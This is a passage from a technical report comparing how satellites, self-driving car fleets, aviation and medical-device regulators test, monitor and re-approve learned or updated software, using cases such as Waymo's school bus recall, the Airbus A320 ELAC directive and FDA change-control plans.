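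Comparing results on identical images is the main way to catch a bad update, because differences between scenes can't explain a change in the results. However, the comparison happens after the update, and 16 of the 20 labels came from the same weather data that supplied labels for training, so an error in those data could affect both training and the comparison. The team had planned to test the new model on 118 images, but the spacecraft developed faults and the mission ended after the first 20.

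The paper does not describe an automatic test before the new model takes over, or a way to restore the old one. Both would have required few resources. The satellite could have kept a copy of the old last layer, and the ground could have sent labels for 20 more images not used in training. Onboard software could then have rejected the new version if it did worse than the old one on those images.

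### When no ground copy has the same weights

The three routes leave the ground team in different positions:

| Route | What the team sends | Can it test the new weights on the ground before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the ground | Images down, weights up | Yes |
| On-board training with prepared data | Commands, and weights down if wanted | Yes, by repeating the training |
| SpIRIT's method | Scores and some thumbnails down, labels up | Only if the satellite sends the weights down first |

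The simplest remedy is to send the changed weights down. The last layer of SpIRIT's model would have used a tiny part of one day's downlink, and the full model would have taken about ten days. Operators could then have run the usual tests on a ground copy with older images. They could not have repeated the flight results exactly, because the full images remained on board.

If the satellite does not transmit its new weights, the team can test the training procedure instead, by running the same update on the ground with many different sets of images and counting how often it makes the model worse. If this never happens in 299 independent trials, the team can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, provided that the orbital data and labels resemble those in the trials. This result applies to the procedure and does not verify the particular weights now on the satellite.

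Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee. Before any update, they calculate a region of weights around the tested network in which every possible network meets a requirement:

average error of the network with weights θ′ ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T

Here T is the region, θ′ is any set of weights in it, and δ is the largest error the team accepts. In the simplest version, each weight has its own permitted interval. After training, software moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest end:

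new weight = min(upper end, max(lower end, trained weight))

If the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.53 and training gives 0.60, the satellite uses 0.53. The guarantee holds whatever data the satellite trained on, so operators on the ground don't need to know the final weights. But it covers only the original task, and its strength depends on how well the test data represent that task. A narrow region may also leave too little room for a useful update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on standard image collections and language tasks, not on a spacecraft.

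*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the idea to networks that choose actions. Engineers list the forbidden actions in each state, and the method finds a region of weights in which the network never ranks a forbidden action highest. The method preserved safe behaviour on the original task in two simple grid games, including one where an agent must avoid holes in the ice. LeLaR receives 39 continuously varying numbers, so engineers would have to divide its states into coarse groups to list them all.

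Some earlier test results still apply after any change to the network's weights. If the network's layout stays the same, so does the number of calculations, and the timing tests remain valid. Tests of the safety cage's response to excessive rotation also remain valid, because the cage checks the satellite's motion without using the network's weights. These tests can't show that the new network will point the satellite correctly.

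## How operators of self-driving cars monitor fleets and re-simulate drives

Operators of self-driving cars have a much longer record of monitoring learned software in service than spacecraft operators do. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis that use trained networks to interpret sensor data and predict what other road users will do. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology. Waymo's engineers routinely re-simulate recorded events and use the results to judge new software. Satellite teams have done both only a few times.

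### One takeover, from the road to a new release

When a trained operator in a test car takes control from the software, engineers call it a disengagement. A disengagement does not show whether the car would have hit something without the operator. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo uses "what if" simulations to answer that question, for example when an operator brakes because another car cuts in.

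When a safety driver takes over, that can mark the recording for review. A car without a safety driver needs other triggers, such as hard braking, contact with another object or a request for remote help.

A self-driving car can return to a depot and unload its data through a cable, so engineers can keep raw sensor data that a satellite would have to discard. A camera that takes ten uncompressed images a second, each with 2 million pixels at 3 bytes per pixel, produces 60 megabytes per second, about 360,000 times the rate of LeLaR's full log.

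To reconstruct the event, engineers give the simulator the car's position, direction, velocity and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. The simulator runs the driving software and moves the simulated car according to its commands. A program then checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user. If necessary, engineers also simulate how the other road users would have reacted.

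The 2020 paper reports 47 contacts over about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. Of these, 18 really happened and 29 happened only in simulations of what would have followed if an operator had not taken over. Without the simulations, Waymo would have counted about 3 contacts per million miles instead of 7.7. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. The simulated contacts are weaker evidence than the real ones because they are predictions by the company's own model.

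Waymo ran each simulation with the software version that was in the car at the time, which was the right choice for measuring how the cars had performed in 2019. To find out whether a newer version would handle the cut-in, engineers have to run that version on the same recording.

When re-simulating a drive, operators can alter the conditions, for example by making another car cut in closer or brake after cutting in. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) reports that Waymo takes its scenarios from driving logs, research on ordinary human driving and reconstructed crashes. The simulated car runs the same behaviour software as the real one.

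Before a release, the cut-in can become one case in a larger test set. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo runs these tests in simulation because there isn't time to repeat many track tests for every release. Some simulations use recorded sensor data and others are fully synthetic. Waymo compares the results with a model of an attentive human driver. It also runs "simulated deployments", which test the software on recorded everyday driving as well as emergencies. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor real driving alone is enough to decide whether a version is ready.

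### When other road users have to react

A recording becomes unreliable once the simulated car departs from the recorded drive, because the other drivers in the recording were reacting to the real car and will repeat the same reactions whatever the simulated car does.

Suppose a Waymo and the car behind it were both travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and neither braked. In the simulation, a new version of the software brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops after three seconds. The recorded car behind keeps going and drives through the simulated Waymo after about 2.8 seconds. A real driver would have braked. If that driver brakes equally hard after a delay, the distance left between the cars is:

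remaining gap = initial gap − speed × reaction time

With a reaction time of 1 second, the gap is 20 − 15 × 1 = 5 metres, and there is no collision. With 1.5 seconds, the gap is −2.5 metres, so the cars collide. The simulation's result for the new software therefore depends on the reaction time assumed for the other driver. The simulation will miss collisions if its drivers react faster than real ones, and report false collisions if they react more slowly.

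The simple overlap check can also miss dangers. A pedestrian who waited at the kerb in the recording will wait in the simulation too, even if the simulated car slows in a way that would have led a real person to cross.

Waymo built its model of human behaviour from published research and its own studies. In 2020 it described such modelling as an active area of research, and it still is. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors for Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that takes simulated drivers through four stages: forming an intention, noticing the risk, responding and colliding. Its drivers mostly brake, and the timing of their responses is closer to that in real crashes than it is in competing simulators. CrashSim is useful for generating realistic crashes, but it doesn't establish what a particular driver would have done in a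 particular recording.

The recorded sensor data also stops matching what the simulated car would sense. If the simulated car is two metres to the left of its recorded position, its cameras should see around a parked van that blocked the view in the recording. The simulator then has to generate new sensor data with realistic range, field of view and delay. Some older methods ignored perception or applied a correction factor, but Waymo's 2022 paper argues that these approaches are too crude for judging a whole driving system.

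A satellite's surroundings are easier to simulate than a car's, because the Earth's magnetic field doesn't respond to InnoCube's commands. Once engineers know the starting state, they can predict the rest from physics alone, except on missions near other agents, such as a docking with a spacecraft that is also manoeuvring. A satellite's hardware is harder to simulate with confidence, because engineers can't inspect it. A mechanic can examine the brakes of a Waymo that brakes strangely, but InnoCube's team had to infer the state of its reaction wheels from telemetry.

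### Waymo's school bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, traces this to a software release of 20 August.

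The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so it sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature caused these violations only after its inputs changed. Waymo does not state in its report whether the new prediction method was a trained network, but retraining a network can cause the same kind of fault in conventional software that uses its outputs.

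Waymo's monitoring picked up the earliest known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus. In October engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first event. The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

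Outsiders had also found the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. It complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required" (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

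The violations continued after the correction. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin count had reached 23 by late January and that the district was again asking Waymo to stay off the roads at those hours. Waymo would have lost some rides, but the restriction would have protected children whether or not the software correction worked.

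One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

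Re-simulating the September cases would not have revealed this problem, because the car had stopped correctly and then acted on a human assistant's wrong answer. To reproduce the event, engineers need a record of the question, the answer and what the assistant could see. A spacecraft team likewise needs to record operators' commands alongside the network's inputs.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Engadget) adds that the agency wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

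The fact that most incidents came after the correction does not prove that the correction failed, because the period after it was much longer. If there were 40 incidents in the two months before the correction and 60 in the ten months after, the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 6. The right comparison is incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, and Waymo would have to supply the number of encounters.

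Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and most US schools close for the summer. Even if a correction removed most of the incidents, other causes might remain, such as wrong answers from remote assistants.

### What companies have to report

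In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the main reporting duty for self-driving cars. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028, three years after it was issued. It applies to companies that NHTSA has named, and to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

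| Crash involving a self-driving car | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

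When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had minor injuries. Waymo claimed that the car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The model puts the human in the same situation as the car, so it can't show whether a careful driver would have approached a school more slowly. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

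The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it did not require Waymo to report school bus violations in which nobody was hit. Companies must separately report safety defects, and NHTSA can demand information about other events once it knows of them. It learned of the school bus violations from the media.

Some commenters wanted the order to also require near-miss reports, total mileage or independent verification. NHTSA declined in May in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), arguing that these would add to companies' work and that the order is an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies. That describes the order's purpose reasonably well, but without mileage the reports can't show whether a rise in crashes comes from worse software or more driving. NHTSA kept the requirements unchanged, asked for renewed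 approval to collect the data, and plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted broader duties in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. A parallel Global Technical Regulation serves countries, including the United States, that use a different UN agreement. It requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation and on tracks and real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment, according to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that vehicles must store safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

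In-service monitoring under these rules covers more than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists draft guidance on short-term reports, periodic reports and safety performance indicators. Work was also under way on examples of cars operating outside their permitted conditions, and on how to turn events from the road into new test scenarios.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but that forecast does not show which countries were applying them by late 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. Its adoption alone therefore placed no new duty on Waymo in the United States. The European Union already had its own regulation for fully automated vehicles, which provides for manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the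 authorities that approved them (EUR-Lex).

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Two voluntary standards describe how engineers can use what they learn on the road. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works but the software misreads the scene. This field is called safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers test to find the unknown hazardous scenarios and make the known ones safe enough.

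Under ISO 21448, this work continues during operation. The developer sets up monitoring before release, then watches for hazards it had not identified and for changes in the surroundings, such as new traffic rules or types of vehicle. When the developer finds either, it assesses the risk and decides whether to restrict or change the function. It then repeats the parts of the analysis and testing that the finding affects.

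The same method applies to InnoCube. Its wheel delay was an unknown scenario until telemetry revealed it. The delay was harmless for a satellite that can take a minute longer to reach its target, but it could be hazardous for one that must turn its solar panels to the Sun before the battery runs out.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. It centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one of those claims. Crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim and on any part of the argument that relies on it. Under the standard, developers choose the thresholds.

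Suppose Waymo claimed that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus in no more than one encounter in 10,000, and that they have 2,000 encounters a week. The claim allows an average of 0.2 violations a week. If violations are independent, the chance of two or more in one week is:

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.018, or about 2 percent

Two violations in a week would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the claim, even if neither caused a crash.

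A single satellite makes too few turns for such an indicator, but its team can attach indicators to the assumptions behind the safety case. LeLaR's simulator assumed that the wheels respond at once. An indicator such as "each wheel responds within two seconds of a command" would have failed on the first turn with a sticky wheel, even though the pointing error still ended below 1 degree. Monitoring assumptions is probably the most useful idea spacecraft teams can take from UL 4600, because it needs no fleet and detects a problem before it causes a failure.

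### One satellite compared with thousands of cars

| | Waymo's cars | InnoCube |
|---|---|---|
| Number in use | 3,871 in a recall of June 2026 | 1 |
| Data | About 60 megabytes per second from one uncompressed camera | 168 bytes per second for a full log of the network |
| Repeat exposure | Thousands of school bus encounters a week | 16 reported turns under the network's control |
| Outside observers | Bus cameras, police, passengers, journalists | Almost none |
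| Hardware | Mechanics can inspect it | Engineers infer its condition from telemetry |

The fleet figure comes from NHTSA (2026), which covers a recall of cars that could enter closed motorway construction zones. The number of encounters comes from Waymo itself.

Repeat exposure makes the largest difference. In a fleet with 2,000 encounters a week, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters appears about twice a week. On InnoCube, at seven turns per experiment, such a fault would appear about once in 143 experiments. Fleet operators can also confirm a complete fix quickly. By the zero-failure bound, about 3,000 encounters without a violation, or a week and a half of driving, would put the fault rate below 0.1 percent.

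Partial improvements are harder to confirm, even for a fleet. To reliably distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, engineers need about 47,000 encounters with each version. Collecting both sets would take nearly a year at this pace. A satellite team can't expect to measure such a difference in orbit and has to rely on simulation.

Operators can also release an update to a fleet gradually. For part of November 2025, some Waymo cars had the correction and others did not, so engineers could in principle compare the two groups in the same traffic. The operator of many identical satellites could do the same. Alternating between two stored software versions on one satellite gives a weaker comparison, because wear or temperature may change between runs.

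Independent reporting is the hardest advantage to reproduce in space. The cameras on Austin's buses recorded violations whether or not Waymo's software recognised them, but InnoCube's operators can rely only on the satellite's own gyroscopes. A star tracker or a photograph of a known landmark would provide a partly independent check. Ground telescopes can sometimes detect tumbling from changes in a satellite's brightness, but they can't confirm an accuracy of 1 degree.

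Other practices from the bus recall do not require a fleet. A spacecraft team can test every function that uses a changed network's outputs, keep looking for the same failure after a correction, and consider whether each recurrence has a new cause. It can also restrict the software's use after a single event. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo without passengers came to a flooded road that it could not cross, and the company changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A satellite team will often have only one event to learn from, so this response suits it better than waiting for the rate of such events to rise.

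## How aviation and medical regulators decide when software needs renewed approval

Aviation regulators can order airlines to stop flying thousands of aircraft until mechanics replace one piece of software. The US medical regulator can approve some software changes before the developer makes them. Spacecraft teams have no direct equivalent of either arrangement, but they could adopt parts of both.

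### From a report to an airworthiness directive

In aviation, a software fault can lead to a new approval in four stages:

1. **Occurrence report.** Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, mechanics and other staff have 72 hours to report an event that could endanger an aircraft. Their company then has another 72 hours to notify the authority. US airlines send service difficulty reports to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
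2. **Investigation.** The manufacturer looks for the cause and works out whether other aircraft could have the same problem. After serious events, an independent body such as the NTSB also investigates.
3. **Airworthiness directive.** If the regulator finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop on other aircraft of the same design, it can order a correction. Nobody may then fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows.
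4. **Approval of a design change.** If the correction changes the design, the manufacturer classifies the change as minor or major.

In aviation, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness, and major otherwise. In Europe, an approved manufacturer can accept its own minor changes, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) generally has to approve major ones.

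EASA's guidance classifies a change to the code of highly critical software as major unless it only varies a parameter within a range verified during the earlier certification. A network's weights are parameters too, but engineers normally verify one set of weights rather than a range around it, so retraining would usually count as major. A verified region of weights, like the one Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose, might qualify for the exception, but whether EASA would accept one is an open question.

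### The A320 flight-control computer

The Airbus A320 case of autumn 2025 shows most of this process. It involved the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which commands the surfaces that raise and lower the aircraft's nose. The ELAC runs conventional rather than learned software, so the case is a precedent only for the procedure.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching between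 the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs).

According to JetBlue's report to the FAA, which appears in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, staff used flight-recorder data to trace the event to the second ELAC, and mechanics replaced it. The system then passed its test, and they found no further faults. The repair was reasonable for one aircraft, but a replacement with the same software would have had the same weakness, and a ground test could not reveal a fault that needed conditions at cruising altitude.

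On 28 November, Airbus warned airlines in *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the problem. In a public statement the same day, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

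Software partly determines whether radiation damage to hardware matters. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that aircraft makers protect against flipped bits mainly by having several channels do the same calculation and comparing the results. Daniels, a software safety engineer, suspects that the L104 software added a function that the other channels did not check and that the software did not protect well enough. He calls this a guess because Airbus had released no further details. Hepher (2025), in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*, reports that Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters it was not responsible for the software behind the function.

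Daniels also describes a protection against radiation damage that would suit a satellite. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If radiation damaged one copy, the software restored it from another and added one to a stored count. Three copies of LeLaR's file would take about 315 kilobytes. Operators could also use the count as telemetry to track how often radiation damages the stored network.

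### The order to airlines

EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the correction compulsory on the day of Airbus' alert. Airlines had to return affected aircraft to the older version, L103+, before their next flight, though each aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. Mechanics could load the older software or replace the computers, and Airbus allowed three working hours per aircraft.

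The FAA issued a matching order the same day, 29 days after the event. It covered 2,007 US aircraft, but the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that only about 550 had a configuration that might need the work. Worldwide, the problem potentially affected around 6,000 aircraft. By 1 December, three days after the order, fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to Airbus (2025).

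They could work this quickly because an approved older version already existed, so Airbus did not have to write and verify new code. Airlines still had to amend their flight manuals to match the older software. A satellite team that stores an earlier network should also keep that network's operating instructions and limits.

The regulators also acted after a single reported event. If each of the 6,000 aircraft makes five flights a day, a fault that occurs once in a million flights would appear about every 33 days, and the next occurrence could be much worse than the first. The regulators based their directives on the possible harm and the shared software, and neither directive gives a failure rate.

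### What investigators found later

The NTSB published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. It lists a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus' assessment, and describes the investigation as ongoing.

EASA then revised its order. It opened a two-week consultation in April with its *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) and issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) on 8 July. The directive keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but lets airlines install later versions that Airbus has approved. In it, EASA still describes the computer's malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. More than eight months after the event, EASA had not established in these documents that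 radiation caused it.

Regulators removed a suspect version long before they had a full explanation. This was sensible because the older version was available and a repeat could have been catastrophic. A satellite team can do the same by returning to its conventional controller.

### EASA's guidance on machine learning

EASA has also published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers learned systems that assist people or work with them. It leaves "advanced automation" for later, so a controller that turns a satellite unattended would probably fall outside it. The guidance is not definitive, but EASA can refer to it when it assesses a particular project.

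Several of its objectives concern systems in service. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) quote them in full in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to LeLaR.

| EASA objective | Possible equivalent for LeLaR |
|---|---|
| Monitor whether inputs stay within the specified range and distribution | Check each starting rotation rate, and how often fast starts occur |
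| Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Compare the requested torque with the permitted torque |
| Record the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards, with a way to retrieve it | Store all inputs and outputs every second and send them down |
| Warn the user about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | Alert operators while they can still change controllers |

The first objective covers distribution as well as range, so it would also catch the drift within tested ranges that ECSS warns about. Under the guidance, manufacturers also plan a continuing safety assessment. They decide which data to record and set their own target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to detect when a design assumption no longer holds.

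In November 2025 EASA began turning its guidance into rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a three-month consultation on the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, and planned a second for 2026. The first contains specifications for trustworthy AI that follow the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. By October 2026 there was no public sign that EASA had adopted the first proposal, so aircraft makers still appear to have guidance on monitoring machine learning but no binding EASA rules specific to it.

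### DLR's flight test of a monitor

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested the first of these objectives in October 2022. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi, and its neural network searched camera images of the landing site for people. DLR used mannequins instead of real people.

One monitor checked whether the drone was flying in the conditions for which the team had designed the network:

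- a height of 20 to 50 metres
- a speed of up to 10 metres per second
- a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical
- a position inside the permitted area

A second monitor measured the brightness, colour saturation, variety of grey levels and number of edges in each image. It compared these with the training images, partly using the Mahalanobis distance. Software marked the network's detections as trustworthy only if neither monitor found a problem.

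The team made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. It then labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects for the network to find.

| | All sampled images | Images within the specified conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of objects that the network found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Across all the images, the network missed about 335 of the 684 objects. Within the specified conditions, it missed 13 percent.

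This is good evidence that simple checks on height, speed and angle can identify images on which a network is unreliable. But the size of the improvement depends on the test flights, because six of the twelve were deliberately flown outside at least one of the three limits. Ordinary operation would presumably produce fewer images outside those limits. Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the monitor would have discarded. A stricter monitor makes the remaining results more reliable but leaves the pilot without the network's help more often.

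Missing 13 percent would still be serious during a landing. If errors in successive images were independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row would be 0.13⁵, or about 1 in 27,000. But a person who blends into the background in one image will probably do so in the next, so the real chance is likely much higher.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The edge measurement was at most 0.01 for these images, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. The other three measurements barely differed with and without tape. Detecting the blur therefore depended on someone having chosen the right property to measure, and the test covered only one artificial fault.

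The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not show whether the monitors would make a landing safer. DLR still published more about its monitors than AFRL did about the ones it had in orbit. A satellite could run DLR's first type of monitor with a few comparisons per second.

### When US medical software needs a new submission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices through a process called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A later change needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The FDA's 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* breaks this test into questions:

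| Question about the change | If yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Record the decision |
| Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Record the decision |
| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control? | Submit |
| Does it need a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? | Submit |
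| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | Submit |

The manufacturer answers these questions itself. If it decides not to submit, it keeps a written justification, which FDA inspectors can later examine and reject. This saves the FDA from reviewing every small correction, but the company making the first judgement has a commercial interest in avoiding delay.

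After retraining, the answer to the last question is often yes. If a new version of a network finds 94 percent of fractures instead of 90 percent, it has improved overall, but the change in performance may still be significant, and the new version may have become worse for some patients. A company that retrained its network every month could need a new submission almost every time.

### Approving changes in advance

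A predetermined change control plan avoids some of those submissions. The manufacturer describes future changes and their test methods when it first applies for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

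1. **Description of modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the network, test the result against fixed criteria and release the update.
3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other.

The FDA explained the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one hypothetical example, software warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans in advance to use new patient data to reduce false alarms while maintaining sensitivity. If a retrained version achieves this under the agreed protocol, the company can release it without another review.

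In a second version of the example, the company finds that its software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. It wants to advertise this, but the plan covered only better detection. Prediction is a new claim, and doctors might use a prediction differently from a detection, so the company has to go back to the FDA.

Fixed criteria also prevent a team from lowering its standards after seeing the results. Suppose the protocol requires a sensitivity of at least 90 percent and no more than five false alarms per patient per day. A version with 88 percent sensitivity and two false alarms fails, even if the company considers it better overall than one that passes with 91 percent and three.

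The FDA has authorised devices with such plans. An early example, authorised in February 2020, was Caption Guidance, which helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart.

### How well hospitals and companies monitor AI devices

A plan is useful only if someone notices that a device needs changing. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Many of these reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

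A system that relies on people filing reports works better for a broken pump than for a network that slowly becomes less accurate. If software misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and nobody will file a report. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for judging whether these devices remain safe and effective.

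Hospitals can test the software on their own patients' data, but many don't. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and only 44 percent had checked for bias. The figures come from a survey and don't show how thorough the checks were.

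Local testing can uncover large problems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. The model was part of a hospital records system and had not gone through FDA clearance, so the study is evidence about the value of local testing, not about the FDA's review.

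In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. It asked which measurements and data to use, what should trigger a response, and how people's use of a device affects the results. The request created no new duties, but it shows that the FDA, despite its long experience with software, was still looking for good ways to detect gradual declines in performance.

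### Comparison with spacecraft

| | Aviation | US medical devices | Spacecraft with learned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Staff, airlines and manufacturers | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Usually nobody outside the project, unless a contract or licence requires it |
| Who decides | The regulator for unsafe conditions and most major changes, the manufacturer for minor ones | The manufacturer first, then the FDA if there is a submission | The project or the satellite's operator |
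| Are triggers fixed in advance? | Legal tests, usually without a failure rate | Legal tests, with numerical criteria in some approved plans | Only if the project sets its own |
| Can others learn from an event? | Yes, from public directives and investigation reports | Partly, from public reports and recalls | Only if the team publishes |

The last row is probably the most important for spacecraft. Only about half a dozen learned controllers are publicly known to have flown, so one unpublished failure could noticeably distort the record. JAXA and ispace published detailed accounts of their losses, and the Würzburg team published its telemetry, but other teams may have good commercial reasons not to publish.

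EASA's July directive also invites reports of similar faults on products that it does not cover. Satellite teams could share fault reports on common parts in the same way. If other satellites carry the same type of reaction wheel as InnoCube, their operators would benefit from knowing about the wheel's delay after power-on, whatever software they use.

The full aviation system would be excessive for a small university satellite, since its owner would mainly lose an experiment if the satellite failed. The case for compulsory reporting is stronger when a learned system controls a docking or works near astronauts, because other people then share the risk.

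### Whether a plan approved in advance could suit onboard networks

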